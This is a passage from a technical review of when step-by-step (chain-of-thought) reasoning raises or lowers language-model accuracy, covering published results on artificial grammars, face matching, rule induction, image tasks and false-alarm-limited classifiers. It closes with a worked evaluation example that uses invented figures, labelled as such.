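Changing the prompt can determine whether step-by-step reasoning helps or harms, even when the task and the possible answers stay the same. In the team allocation puzzles of MuSR, a collection of long reasoning problems, the model reads a story about several people and chooses the best way to assign them to jobs. Sprague and colleagues tested nine models on these puzzles with and without one solved example.

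| Model | Gain without an example | Gain with one example |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −6.4 | 35.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.6 | 25.6 |
| Phi-3 Small | −14.4 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.8 | 15.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.0 | 8.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Mistral 7B | −8.0 | −0.4 |
| Qwen 2 7B | −7.6 | −6.8 |
| Qwen 2 72B | −8.8 | −10.4 |

With the example, the average effect of chain-of-thought across the nine models went from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 10.0. Gemini's accuracy with direct answers barely changed, from 55.2% to 54.4%, while its accuracy with chain-of-thought rose from 48.8% to 90.0%. Unparseable replies cannot explain Gemini's improvement, because all of its chain-of-thought answers were readable without the example.

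Sprague and colleagues think the last step of the puzzle is hard to follow from the instructions and clearer in the example. Writing out the comparison of possible teams helps a lot once a model has a method for it, but without a method, a long chain of thought gives the model more chances to go wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 17.2 points without an example, so a stronger model could apparently find the method itself.

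An evaluator who tested team allocation only without a solved example would conclude that reasoning harms it, but adding an example to the prompt would put it among the tasks that reasoning helps most. The kind of work and the answer space are the same in both cases. The result also weakens Sprague and colleagues' general finding that solved examples make little difference to where chain-of-thought helps. They base that finding on averages and treat team allocation as an exception.

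Examples in the prompt can also make chain-of-thought seem more broadly useful than it is. Pan and colleagues report that in a planning task with stacks of blocks, chain-of-thought helped only when the examples closely resembled the test problems, and the gain faded quickly as the problems became more complex than the examples.

### Do newer models follow the same pattern?

Results from 2026 still show the largest effects on mathematics, but they also include sizeable gains elsewhere. Lei and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by subject area, which keeps the four-option format fixed. These are the gains from the built-in reasoning mode over the strict request:

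| Model | Humanities | Social sciences | Science and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.7 | 5.9 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.0 | 2.3 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 5.7 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.2 | 1.5 | 5.9 |

Three of the four models gained at least as much in the humanities as in science and mathematics. At face value, this contradicts the 2024 results.

Most of the apparent contradiction comes from how the subjects are grouped and how the gains are measured. MMLU's humanities include formal logic and Moral Scenarios, where each answer combines two verdicts. For Qwen3-32B, these two subjects account for about 3.6 of the 6.0 points. The gains in science and mathematics are also understated, because Qwen3-235B still reasoned in a third of its strict replies there and DeepSeek, starting at 88.9%, could gain at most 11.1 points. Reasoning removed 53% of DeepSeek's errors in science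 and mathematics, compared with 44% in the humanities.

Professional law contributed another 1.7 points of Qwen3-32B's gain in the humanities. Accuracy on its 1,534 questions rose from 59.5% to 64.7%, which is unlikely to be due to chance with that many questions. But Qwen3-4B lost 1.7 points on the same questions, so the benefit may depend on how well a model reasons about law. The gain also might not carry over to chain-of-thought prompting, because the built-in mode produces longer and better-trained reasoning than a prompt does.

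GPT-5.4 seems to reproduce the old pattern almost exactly. With its reasoning mode off, adding the strict request changed its accuracy by less than one point on BoolQ, StrategyQA and MMLU, but lowered it by 22.7 points on GSM8K and 28.5 on MATH. At least 99.8% of its replies on every benchmark complied with the request, which makes it look like the clearest case.

However, GPT-5.4 gave mostly bare answers to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions even when Lei and colleagues told it to think step by step. It was probably answering them directly before the strict request too. If so, the small differences on these questions are between one direct answer and another, and they don't measure the value of reasoning. Only the mathematics results show what happens when the model stops reasoning.

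### A comparison that would separate the two

A crossed design would vary the task family, the answer space and the prompt independently, so that every combination is tested. It could work as follows:

1. Collect questions from several families, such as arithmetic, logic, recall of single facts and combinations of facts. Each must have one short answer that is easy to check.
2. Write every question in three forms: yes or no, multiple-choice and free text. In the yes-or-no form, propose the correct answer half the time.
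3. Run each form with a forced direct answer and with chain-of-thought, both with and without solved examples.
4. Score the content of the answer and accept reasonable rounding, so that free answers do not fail on presentation.

The evaluator needs the solved examples because of results like those on team allocation. The question families should also have similar accuracy with direct answering. If the model already gets nearly every question in one family right, it has little room to improve, which could be mistaken for a lack of benefit from step-by-step reasoning. The evaluator should match the families using a different model's answers, because if they choose questions the tested model happened to get wrong, its later scores will rise by chance alone.

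For mathematics and facts, with multiple-choice and free answers, the design yields four gains. The evaluator can compare the families within one answer space, and the answer spaces within one family. A third quantity shows whether the answer space matters more for one family than for the other:

interaction = (gain on mathematics, free − gain on mathematics, choice) − (gain on facts, free − gain on facts, choice)

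Before calculating the interaction between subject and answer format, the evaluator should divide each multiple-choice gain by 1 − 1 ÷ k, where k is the number of options, to correct for guessing. Otherwise, listing the options would shrink a large gain on mathematics by more points than a small gain on facts, and the interaction would be positive even if listing them had no other effect.

Measuring an interaction takes many questions because the estimate combines the uncertainty of four gains. If 40% of the answers switch between right and wrong in each comparison, and the changes are unrelated, an evaluation needs about 1,260 questions per family to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point interaction. The correction for guessing raises that number somewhat.

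A team that cannot run the full design should test two combinations that existing benchmarks rarely cover, multiple-choice mathematics questions and factual questions with open answers. Comparing them would help distinguish the two explanations, because mathematics will gain more from step-by-step reasoning if the kind of work matters most, and factual questions will gain more if the answer space matters most. Under the same assumptions, about 630 questions for each combination would be enough to detect a 10-point difference.

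## On which tasks does step-by-step reasoning lower accuracy?

Most reports of harm come from tasks that require a model to learn from examples, interpret images, follow detailed instructions or avoid false alarms. If a model also reasons in its direct answers, the two conditions become more alike, which usually shrinks a measured harm and seldom creates one. Extraction errors and cut-off replies are a bigger concern when checking a measured harm, and may explain much of the apparent harm in Vaddi's legal study.

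### Artificial grammars

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested chain-of-thought on six tasks adapted from psychology, on which people do worse when they put their thoughts into words. Chain-of-thought clearly lowered performance on three of them. They turned to psychology because existing benchmarks are often designed to reward reasoning. They note that MMLU-Pro's creators cited as a strength of their benchmark that chain-of-thought raised scores on it but lowered them on the original MMLU.

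The first task uses invented grammars. Each grammar is a network of points joined by arrows, with a letter on every arrow, and any path from start to finish spells a valid string. The model receives 15 valid strings, such as FDXDC, DGUMQR and FDMQUQC, and must classify a new one, such as DGBDQC, as valid or invalid under the same grammar. The test has 4,400 questions from 100 grammars, and half of the strings to classify are valid.

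| Model | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% | −23.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% | −8.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% | −8.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% | −6.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.5% | 58.3% | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 51.5% | −2.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.7% | 57.9% | −1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% | 1.8 |

The study's best-known figure, a drop of 36.3 points, is not in this table because it compares two different models and so includes the effects of their other differences. On a subset of 440 questions, GPT-4o scored 94.0% with direct answers, and o1-preview, whose built-in reasoning the team could not turn off, scored 57.7%. GPT-4o itself fell to 62.5% with chain-of-thought on what appears to be the same subset, a drop of 31.5 points. Those questions came from only ten grammars, so the 23.1-point drop on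 the full set is more reliable.

In a sample reply, GPT-4o rejected the string DGBDQC for having six letters, wrongly stating that all the example strings had seven. Nine of the 15 examples were shorter. Liu and colleagues suggest that language is poorly suited to describing such patterns. People can often recognize valid strings without being able to state the rule, and some studies found that trying to find the rule made them less accurate.

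Most of the checks support the finding that chain-of-thought lowered GPT-4o's accuracy. The direct prompt asked for only yes or no, and the output was limited to 10 tokens, which left no room for reasoning. A model that favoured one answer would score about 50%, so that bias can't explain the direct score of 87.5%. Raising the temperature to 0.5 or 0.7 changed each score by at most one point. Chain-of-thought also lowered accuracy on two simpler kinds of grammar, by 12.0 and 17.2 points, but on the simplest kind GPT-4o got every answer right with both methods.

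Questions about the same grammar are related, so the 4,400 questions provide less evidence than 4,400 independent ones would. Even if they were equivalent to only 100 independent questions, GPT-4o's drop would be about 3.5 standard errors. The evidence for the drops of around 2 points in three of the Llama models is much weaker.

Liu and colleagues do not report how many replies were unparseable. For extraction failures to explain the whole drop, at least 23.1% of GPT-4o's reasoned replies would have to contain the right answer but be unreadable or cut off. This seems unlikely, since the sample reply fits easily within the 1,000-token limit and ends with a clear "No". A rule that sometimes picked up the wrong yes or no could also pull the score towards 50%, so the saved replies should be rescored. The token limit would matter more with complex grammars. Petty et al. (2026) explain that in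 a related task, where the model is given the grammar, the reasoning needed to solve every case grows with the size of the grammar and the length of the string.

It is unclear whether newer models still lose accuracy when they reason step by step. *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) tested GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini on three classic artificial-language experiments, but it measured how closely the models resembled people rather than how accurate they were.

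### Faces

In the original face experiment, people watched a video of a bank robber and later tried to pick out the robber from eight similar faces. Of those who had first written a description of the robber, 38% chose correctly, compared with 64% of those who had not. Psychologists call this effect verbal overshadowing.

Liu and colleagues asked models which of five candidates matched a computer-generated face, where all the faces fit the same description of race, gender, age, eyes and hair. Guessing would score 20%. Over 500 problems, chain-of-thought lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 64.0% to 51.2%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 66.0% to 54.6% and Claude 3 Opus's from 44.0% to 29.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell only from 97.8% to 94.8%. Two InternVL2 models also did slightly worse with chain-of-thought, but their results are little evidence about reasoning because they scored below chance with and without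 it, often replying that all the images showed the same person.

A model that writes about five images might lose track of their order, so in one test GPT-4o saw only two at a time and was asked whether they were of the same person. Accuracy still fell, from 72% with direct answering to 62% with step-by-step reasoning, though with 100 problems this difference could be due to chance. In another test, the candidates had different descriptions, which should have made the task easier. Step-by-step reasoning reduced accuracy from 61% to 32% on 100 problems, a drop far too large to be due to chance.

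Step-by-step reasoning therefore does seem to lower these models' accuracy on this task, but the cause is less certain. The image generator produced each matching pair together in one picture, so the two images may share details other than the face. Direct answering could benefit from those details even if describing a face doesn't reduce accuracy. Photographs of the same people taken on different days would be a better test.

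### Labels with exceptions

In the third task, the model learns to sort ten vehicles into two classes. It receives feedback after every guess and goes through the list up to 15 times, stopping after a pass with no mistakes. The climate a vehicle suits, cold or warm, correctly predicts the class of eight of the ten. Each vehicle also has a unique licence plate, so a model that looks up the plates in the earlier feedback can get all ten right on the second pass.

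GPT-4o needed 2.9 passes on average with direct answers and 12.5 with chain-of-thought. The average rose from 2.3 to 6.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 2.4 to 5.5 for Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4o did better with chain-of-thought on the first pass, when every vehicle was new, but then stalled at about eight correct out of ten, the share that fits the climate rule.

Looking for a rule can thus improve accuracy on new vehicles but reduce it on familiar ones. Liu and colleagues then told GPT-4o to focus on the plate and first check for an earlier vehicle with the same plate. With this instruction, both chain-of-thought and direct answering got every vehicle right on the second pass in all 15 trials. With a vaguer instruction to focus on the plate, chain-of-thought succeeded in only 11 of 30 trials. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from the strategy the model uses when asked to reason, which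 a better prompt can change.

The conversation history may add to the harm. It apparently included the model's earlier reasoning, so after several passes the correct labels were scattered among dozens of explanations. An evaluator could test this by deleting the old reasoning and keeping only the guesses and feedback. The successful trials don't show whether a long history lowers accuracy, because they ended before the history grew long.

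### Where the human parallel failed

On the other three tasks, reasoning before answering makes people less accurate but had mixed effects on models. In one, the model must decide whether two statements can both be true, such as "If A then it is always the case that B" and "A, but it is not the case that B". People get worse at spotting the contradiction after trying to explain it away. On one of the three datasets, chain-of-thought raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.2% to 93.9% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 55.6% to 81.6%. Liu and colleagues think that models, unlike most of the people tested, can draw on formal logic from their training. But on the two larger datasets, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus lost about 4 to 8 percentage points with chain-of-thought.

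In the second task, the model receives a picture of two glasses and chooses how far to fill one so that both would pour at the same angle. Step-by-step reasoning did not significantly change the accuracy of any of the five models, but a test with 100 questions could have missed a difference of several percentage points.

The third task is to choose the best of four apartments, each described by 80 statements. People struggle to remember so many details, but a model can reread them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 10 to 14 points with step-by-step reasoning, depending on how close the apartments were in quality. Llama 3.1 70B, however, fell from 44% to 5% on one of the three sets, the largest drop in the study. The team reports that this model often failed to return an answer after reasoning, which lowered its score, so the drop is not evidence of worse judgement.

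This affects the study's general claim that psychology is a good guide to where chain-of-thought fails. Liu and colleagues drew 100,000 random sets of 50 results from Sprague and colleagues' data, and none had as large an average drop in accuracy as their own 50 results. But those 50 results include Llama's three apartment scores and the comparison between o1-preview and GPT-4o.

The vehicle results are published mainly as numbers of passes, but the other 47 results can be averaged from the published accuracies. On average, step-by-step reasoning lowers accuracy by only 0.3 points across these 47 results, and raises it by 2.8 points across the 43 that remain without the four doubtful ones. That gain is probably still smaller than on a typical set of benchmarks, so the guide may help identify tasks where harm is more likely than usual, but each task still needs testing.

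### Finding the rule behind a few examples

Artificial grammars are one case of a wider problem, in which a model must work out a rule from examples and apply it. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, tested 16 models on nine datasets of this kind. Some contain grid puzzles, and others ask the model to translate sentences into an invented notation. In a problem about lists of numbers, the examples include these:

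- [43, 47, 41, 83, 0, 22] becomes [22].
- [20, 89, 0, 53, 73] becomes [53, 73].

The rule is to keep everything after the first zero, so [18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93] becomes [53, 40, 93].

Chain-of-thought prompting lowered accuracy by 5.1 points on average. Accuracy fell in 126 of the 142 combinations of model and dataset. The average loss ranged from 2.5 points on ARC, a set of grid puzzles, to 9.9 on RAVEN, in which the model completes a pattern of symbols. On the two datasets that allowed the number of examples to vary, the loss grew as the number increased.

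This need not contradict the gains that Sprague and colleagues found on symbolic tasks, because most of those tasks give the model the rules to apply, while here it has to discover them.

Zheng and colleagues tested several explanations for the lower accuracy. One is that a chain of thought puts hundreds of tokens between the examples and the answer, which makes it harder for the model to continue the pattern. To test the effect of distance apart from the content of the reasoning, they had six models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as the recitation got longer.

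They also removed the final answer from each chain of thought, placed the remaining reasoning before the examples, and asked for a direct answer. Accuracy rose substantially but stayed below that of ordinary direct answering. On two datasets, meaningless text lowered accuracy less than real reasoning did. Part of the loss therefore comes from the distance between the examples and the answer, and some of the rest comes from the content of the reasoning.

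The team next tested whether models have more trouble finding the rule or applying it. On the list problems and MiniSCAN, a set of puzzles in an invented language, models were worse at stating the rule than at applying a correct one. Yet they often reached the right answer after stating a wrong rule. On MiniSCAN, they stated and applied the rule correctly in 5.3% of cases, but chain-of-thought answers were right 16.7% of the time. On the list problem above, Llama 3.1 405B wrote a program that would have returned the wrong list, [89, 21, 53, 40], but then gave the correct answer.

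Zheng and colleagues conclude that models also recognize patterns without spelling them out, and that in many cases this lets them answer correctly even when their written reasoning is wrong. Among correct chain-of-thought answers to the list problems, cases with a wrong stated rule and a correct direct answer were 7.5 times as common as cases with a correct stated rule and a wrong direct answer. This ratio is consistent with their conclusion but doesn't prove it, because the direct and chain-of-thought answers to each question came from separate runs, and some questions may be easy to answer but hard to explain.

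Reasoning in the baseline is an unlikely source of this harm. The reported token totals imply that direct replies averaged only about 57 tokens on three of the datasets, including the grid or list itself. Three other problems remain:

- Both prompts asked for JSON, so the model had to reason inside a JSON field. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, requesting a format cost open-weight models 3.9 points on average, not far below the loss here.
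- Long reasoning full of brackets and quotation marks can break JSON, and the study doesn't report how many replies were unparseable. Mistral Small 3 scored exactly 0% on 901 grid puzzles with a more elaborate reasoning prompt, compared with 32.7% with ordinary chain-of-thought, which suggests that the program could not read its replies.
- The examples in the prompt showed only inputs and outputs, never worked reasoning. On the team allocation puzzles in the previous section, one worked example turned an average loss into a gain.

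Running the same questions with free-text reasoning and a worked example would address all three.

Models trained to reason at length do better than these results might suggest. DeepSeek-R1 and its base model, DeepSeek-V3, make a useful, if imperfect, comparison:

| Dataset | V3, direct answer | V3, chain-of-thought | R1, built-in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniARC (grid puzzles) | 27.5% | 15.4% | 28.9% |
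| COGS (invented notation) | 30.8% | 14.0% | 24.0% |
| RAVEN (symbol patterns) | 21.1% | 9.0% | 27.6% |

Prompted reasoning harmed V3 on all three benchmarks, but R1 beat V3's direct answers on RAVEN and roughly matched them on MiniARC. Longer reasoning lets a model propose a rule, test it against the examples and try another. Results from chain-of-thought prompting on an older model are therefore a poor guide to how a newer reasoning model will do. However, the reasoning models used about 40 times as many output tokens as the models that answered directly, and two of the three reasoning models did worse than those models on average.

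### Questions about images

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, compared direct answers with chain-of-thought for 14 models on 12 kinds of image task. Reasoning helped on mathematics (6.1 points), science (2.9) and questions about several images (4.9). It lowered average accuracy on three tasks:

- **Visual grounding** (−4.6 points): the model gives the coordinates of a box around something in the picture, such as a pink shirt.
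- **Knowledge questions** (−3.3 points): the model combines the picture with general knowledge, for example by naming a famous player of the sport shown.
- **Counting** (−4.8 points): the model says how many objects there are. In one picture with nine, Qwen2.5-VL-7B listed seven and answered seven.

The grounding result is the hardest to interpret because the prompts were confusing. They required an option letter, although there were no options, and required the answer both in an answer box and as JSON. In the published example, the reference answer gives one corner of the bounding box, its width and its height. InternVL3-38B's chain-of-thought reply gave two opposite corners instead, apparently on another scale. A scorer that doesn't convert between these coordinate formats would mark a good answer wrong. If models used different formats for chain-of-thought and direct answers, the measured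 harm would partly reflect that difference.

Format matters less for knowledge and counting questions because their answers are simpler. However, each test used only 200 questions. If switching prompts changed whether a model answered correctly on 20% of them, the standard error of its accuracy gain would be about 3.2 points. Averaging over 14 models makes the estimate more precise, but less than it would if the models hadn't all answered the same questions. Without published confidence intervals that account for this overlap, we can't rule out chance, especially for the loss on knowledge questions.

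Jin and colleagues suggest that the extra steps distract models from tasks that depend on looking at an image. They also found that models mentioned rechecking the image less often as reasoning went on. In one model whose internal attention they measured, attention shifted from the image to the text the model had already written. But they observed this on mathematics and logic problems, not on the tasks where reasoning lowered accuracy, so it is only indirect evidence about the cause.

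Chain-of-thought tended to improve larger models' accuracy on logic and algorithm puzzles with images, but often reduced that of smaller models. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a commercial reasoning model, beat its ordinary version by 24.7 points on the algorithm puzzles. As with DeepSeek, this comparison is between two separately trained models.

### Following instructions

*When Thinking Fails* (2025) examines how reasoning can make models worse at following instructions. These instructions typically limit the form of a reply, for example "use fewer than 50 words" or "do not use commas". A long chain of thought could distract a model from these limits or lead it to add an explanation that breaks them.

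The measured harm depends heavily on whether the scorer checks the whole reply or only the final answer. A reply with a 200-word chain of thought and a final answer under 50 words fails a 50-word limit if the whole reply is scored, but passes if only the final answer is. Developers whose users see the whole reply should score all of it, while researchers should separate out the final answer before scoring. The prompt should also state which part the limit applies to, because "use fewer than 50 words" and "think step by step" otherwise conflict.

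Some reasoning models discard a correct answer they have been given and start reasoning again, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026).

### When false alarms are costly

Reasoning can raise a classifier's accuracy and still make it less useful. For example, if a filter flags harmful messages and nearly all messages are harmless, even a low false-alarm rate would give reviewers too many messages to check. The operator may therefore allow no more than 1% of harmless messages to be flagged. What matters then is recall at that rate, which is the share of harmful messages the filter still catches.

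*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) compared answers with and without reasoning on safety classification and on detecting false statements made by language models. Reasoning generally improved accuracy and increased how often a positive case scored higher than a negative one. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, models caught more positive cases without reasoning on most of the datasets. This was true both of models trained for these tasks and of general reasoning models.

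A likely reason is that a model assigns a very high probability to its verdict once it has written an argument for it. Suppose a filter checks 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages. Without reasoning, it flags 850 harmful and 150 harmless ones, so its accuracy is 85%. Because its scores vary, the operator can raise the threshold until it flags only 10 harmless messages, and it might still catch 600 harmful ones.

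With reasoning, the model flags 900 harmful and 30 harmless messages, for an accuracy of 93.5%, but it gives all 930 almost the same score, so no threshold can separate the harmful messages from the harmless ones. To reduce false alarms to 10, the operator would have to keep a random third of the flagged messages, which would catch only 300 harmful ones.

If tied scores are the cause, averaging the verdicts from several chains of thought should restore some of the lost recall, though this takes more compute. The result also applies to ranking more generally. Someone who reads only the top of a ranked list needs the model to order its most confident cases well, and a metric averaged over the whole list can be high even when the model orders those cases badly.

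### When the first answer was right

Step-by-step reasoning can lower accuracy when a model starts with the right answer and then reasons toward a wrong one. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extended reasoning helped on questions where a speaker doesn't mean their words literally, but lowered accuracy in some other categories, including intuitive physics and questions that depend on which words a phrase applies to.

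*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) looked at theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. A typical question is where Anna will look for her keys if Ben moved them while she was out. Models failed more often when they reasoned for longer, but this could be because harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning. Limiting the number of reasoning tokens reduced the failures, which is better evidence that long reasoning itself lowers accuracy.

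The models also tended to start from the listed options and generate a justification for one. Making them produce an answer before matching it to the options helped, so part of this harm depends on the answer space.

The survey of reasoning models reports a similar pattern more widely, with accuracy often rising and then falling as reasoning gets longer. The results on small puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*, where model versions without reasoning matched or beat those with it, also fit this pattern. In these cases, shorter reasoning may work better than a direct answer or a long chain of thought, so an evaluator should test several lengths before concluding that a task is better answered directly.

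### How well each harm survives the checks

| Task family | Reported effect | Artefacts ruled out or unlikely | Artefacts still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammars | −23.1 points for GPT-4o; seven of eight models lost accuracy | Reasoning in the baseline, bias towards yes or no, temperature | Extraction errors |
| Face recognition | −3.0 to −14.4 points for the four models that scored above chance | Reasoning in the baseline | Extraction errors, shared details other than the face |
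| Labels with exceptions | 3.1 to 9.6 more passes | Reasoning in the baseline | Prompt wording, old reasoning left in the history |
| Rules inferred from examples | −5.1 points on average | Reasoning in the baseline | Reasoning inside JSON, unparseable replies, lack of worked examples |
| Visual grounding | −4.6 points on average | None clearly | Coordinate systems, conflicting format instructions |
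| Knowledge questions about images, counting | −3.3 and −4.8 points on average | Different answer formats | Chance, extraction errors, length limits |
| Following instructions | Worse compliance | Unclear | Whether the scorer reads the reasoning as part of the reply |
| Detection at 1% false alarms | Lower recall on most datasets, despite higher accuracy | Comparison of different models | Tied scores from a single chain of thought |
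| Common sense and theory of mind | Harm in some categories, or with long reasoning | None clearly | Question difficulty, listed options, chance |

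## What does a complete comparison look like, worked through with numbers?

The following example uses invented figures. A company is building an assistant for its accounts department and wants to know whether to use chain-of-thought prompting. The assistant handles three task families:

- **Arithmetic:** for example, totalling an invoice after a discount.
- **Document classification:** choosing a label for a document, such as "contract" or "complaint".
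- **Rules with exceptions:** approving or rejecting an expense claim, given 20 past decisions that mostly follow a spending limit but make exceptions for certain suppliers.

The company needs to choose a prompt for each family. Its researchers also want to know how much written reasoning itself contributes.

### The plan

The evaluator collects 500 questions per family and weights the families equally, because staff send each kind of request equally often. Both prompts have the same layout and tell the model to end with "Answer:" and its answer. The direct prompt requests only the answer, while the chain-of-thought prompt tells the model to think step by step first. The model answers each question once with each prompt, with a limit of 2,048 tokens per reply. If 20% of the answers change between right and wrong when the prompt changes, 500 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a true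 gain of about 5.6 points, so the test could easily miss smaller effects.

The evaluator sets aside another 50 questions per family for adjusting the prompts and the answer extraction. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from government institutes in nine countries and the European Union, warns against tuning a test on the questions used for the final result. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80% of the questions for tuning, but says the absolute number matters more than the percentage. Fifty are enough here because the evaluator has little to adjust. Both prompts should get the same amount of tuning, or the measured gain will partly reflect the difference in tuning.

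### The first result

The first run uses the requested baseline and strict scoring.

| Family | Chain-of-thought | Direct answer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 80% | 70% | 10 |
| Document classification | 62% | 70% | −8 |
| Rules with exceptions | 55% | 68% | −13 |
| Average | 65.7% | 69.3% | −3.7 |

These figures suggest that reasoning helps with arithmetic, harms the other two task families and does slightly more harm than good overall. A significance test would not show that anything is wrong with them. On classification, for example, chain-of-thought corrects 45 answers and spoils 85, so the 95% interval for the change in accuracy is −12.4 to −3.6 points, which excludes zero.

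Unparseable replies could account for all of the harm on classification, but for very little of the harm on rules with exceptions. On classification, the extractor finds no answer in 60 chain-of-thought replies (12%) and 5 direct ones (1%). Depending on how many of these replies are correct, the gain from chain-of-thought could be anywhere from −9 to 4 points. On rules with exceptions, 6 chain-of-thought replies (1.2%) and no direct ones are unparseable, so the gain must be between −13 and −11.8 points.

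### Rescoring the same replies

The evaluator reads the unparseable replies. Most of those on classification end with a sentence such as "This document is best described as a contract", without the word "Answer:". Of the 60 chain-of-thought replies, 55 give the right label, and all 5 direct replies do. With content scoring, accuracy on classification is 73% with chain-of-thought and 71% with direct answers, so chain-of-thought's 8-point loss becomes a 2-point gain.

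On rules with exceptions, five of the six unparseable replies contain the right decision. The sixth hit the length limit, and it reaches the wrong decision when the evaluator reruns it with a higher limit. Accuracy with chain-of-thought rises to 56%, still 12 points below the 68% for direct answers. The arithmetic result does not change, so the average gain is now zero.

The evaluator also reads a random sample of the parsed replies from both conditions and finds that the extractor identified each reply's answer correctly.

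Karmakar and Chatterjee's scoring rule had misread most of the chain-of-thought replies on ARC-Challenge, so they corrected the scores in two ways. Searching the replies for phrases such as "Final answer" gave an average score of 75.5%. Adding an answer cue to the end of each reply and having the model choose a letter gave 80.8%, compared with 79.6% for the prompts that did not ask for reasoning.

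The two repairs gave different results for one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, which scored 71.0% with the phrase search and 89.6% with the added cue. The model had often repeated itself until it reached the length limit, which made the phrase search unreliable. The added cue produces an answer even from an unfinished chain of thought, so the higher score may include answers that the model would not have reached by itself. When two rescoring methods differ this much, the evaluator should read the replies before choosing a method.

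The company does lose 8 points on classification as long as its software reads answers with the strict rule. But the remedy is to change the extractor or the format instruction, since removing the reasoning would not fix the underlying fault.

### Taking the reasoning out of the direct answers

The answer to the researchers' question also depends on what the direct replies contain. On classification and rules with exceptions, every direct reply is only a label or decision. On arithmetic, 375 of the 500 direct replies are longer than 16 tokens, so w is 75%. All 375 contain working, despite the instruction to give only the answer.

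The evaluator therefore runs a forced baseline, prefilling "Answer:" and stopping the model after 16 tokens. Baseline accuracy on arithmetic falls from 70% to 40%, so the gain from chain-of-thought rises from 10 points to 40. Forcing changes nothing in the other two families, where the model was already giving bare answers.

The corrected gain provides a check on these numbers:

(1 − 0.75) × 40 = 10

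This equals the gain over the requested baseline, as expected if the working in the direct replies explains the whole difference. The evaluator can check this more closely by scoring the long and short replies separately. Of the 375 long replies, 300 (80%) are correct, the same rate as with chain-of-thought. Of the 125 short replies, 50 (40%) are correct, the same rate as with forced answers. The results therefore show no sign that prefilling itself lowered the model's accuracy.

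Real results fit the formula less closely. On BIG-Bench Hard, Ariel and colleagues measured a w of 39% for Qwen4-Max and a gain of 16.2 points over the forced baseline. The formula predicts a gain of 9.9 points over the requested baseline, but they measured 8.0. Counting replies that contain reasoning predicts the gap between the two baselines better than counting long replies. Across their models on GSM8K, the share of direct replies with a reasoning step explained 66% of the variation in that gap, while w explained 41%.

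The invented comparison now has three sets of gains, all for the same model and questions:

| Baseline and scoring | Arithmetic | Classification | Exceptions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested, strict | 10 | −8 | −13 | −3.7 |
| Requested, content | 10 | 2 | −12 | 0 |
| Forced, content | 40 | 2 | −12 | 10 |

The average goes from a harm to no effect to a benefit. Rescoring causes the first change, and replacing the baseline causes the second.

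### Could the remaining effects be chance?

The evaluator counts the answers that chain-of-thought corrects and spoils, using content scoring, and calculates paired intervals.

| Family and baseline | Corrected | Spoiled | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, requested | 70 | 20 | 10 | 6.4 to 13.6 |
| Arithmetic, forced | 210 | 10 | 40 | 35.4 to 44.6 |
| Classification, either | 45 | 35 | 2 | −1.5 to 5.5 |
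| Exceptions, either | 40 | 100 | −12 | −16.5 to −7.5 |

The harm on rules with exceptions is too large to be due to chance. On classification, the interval includes zero, so reasoning may help by a few points, make no difference or hurt slightly. If the true gain is 2 points and 16% of the answers change, as they did here, the evaluator would need about 3,100 questions for an 80% chance of detecting that gain.

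The two families' gains differ by 14 points, with an interval from 8.3 to 19.7, so the evaluator can conclude that reasoning affects the families differently.

The average over the requested baseline is 0, with an interval from −2.3 to 2.3. A clear gain on arithmetic and a clear harm on rules with exceptions cancel out, so the average and its interval alone would look like good evidence that reasoning makes little difference to this assistant.

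These intervals apply to only one wording of the prompts. The evaluator reruns the rules-with-exceptions task using four more pairs of prompts and measures losses of 9 to 14 points, so the harm does not depend on a single wording. A prompt with a different strategy might still remove the harm. As with the licence plates in the vehicle task, the evaluator could tell the model to look for an earlier decision about the same supplier before applying the general rule.

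### The verdict

The company will ask for direct answers without forcing them, so it should use the gains over the requested baseline. Once it has fixed the extractor, it can choose between these policies:

| Where the assistant uses chain-of-thought | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 69.7% |
| Everywhere | 69.7% |
| Arithmetic only | 73.0% |
| Arithmetic and classification | 73.7% |

Using chain-of-thought only for arithmetic is the best-supported choice. Adding classification might bring another 0.7 points on average, but the gain is uncertain and classification replies would take longer. The arithmetic-only policy also requires software that can identify the type of each request. If staff sent many more expense claims than invoices, using chain-of-thought for every request would be worse than answering every request directly.

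The researchers should use the gains over the forced baseline. At least with these prompts, written reasoning raises scores by about 40 points on arithmetic and lowers them by about 12 points on rules with exceptions. They cannot yet tell whether it helps with classification. The 40-point gain includes any benefit from the extra computation, which they could estimate with a filler-token control.

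### What should the evaluator report?

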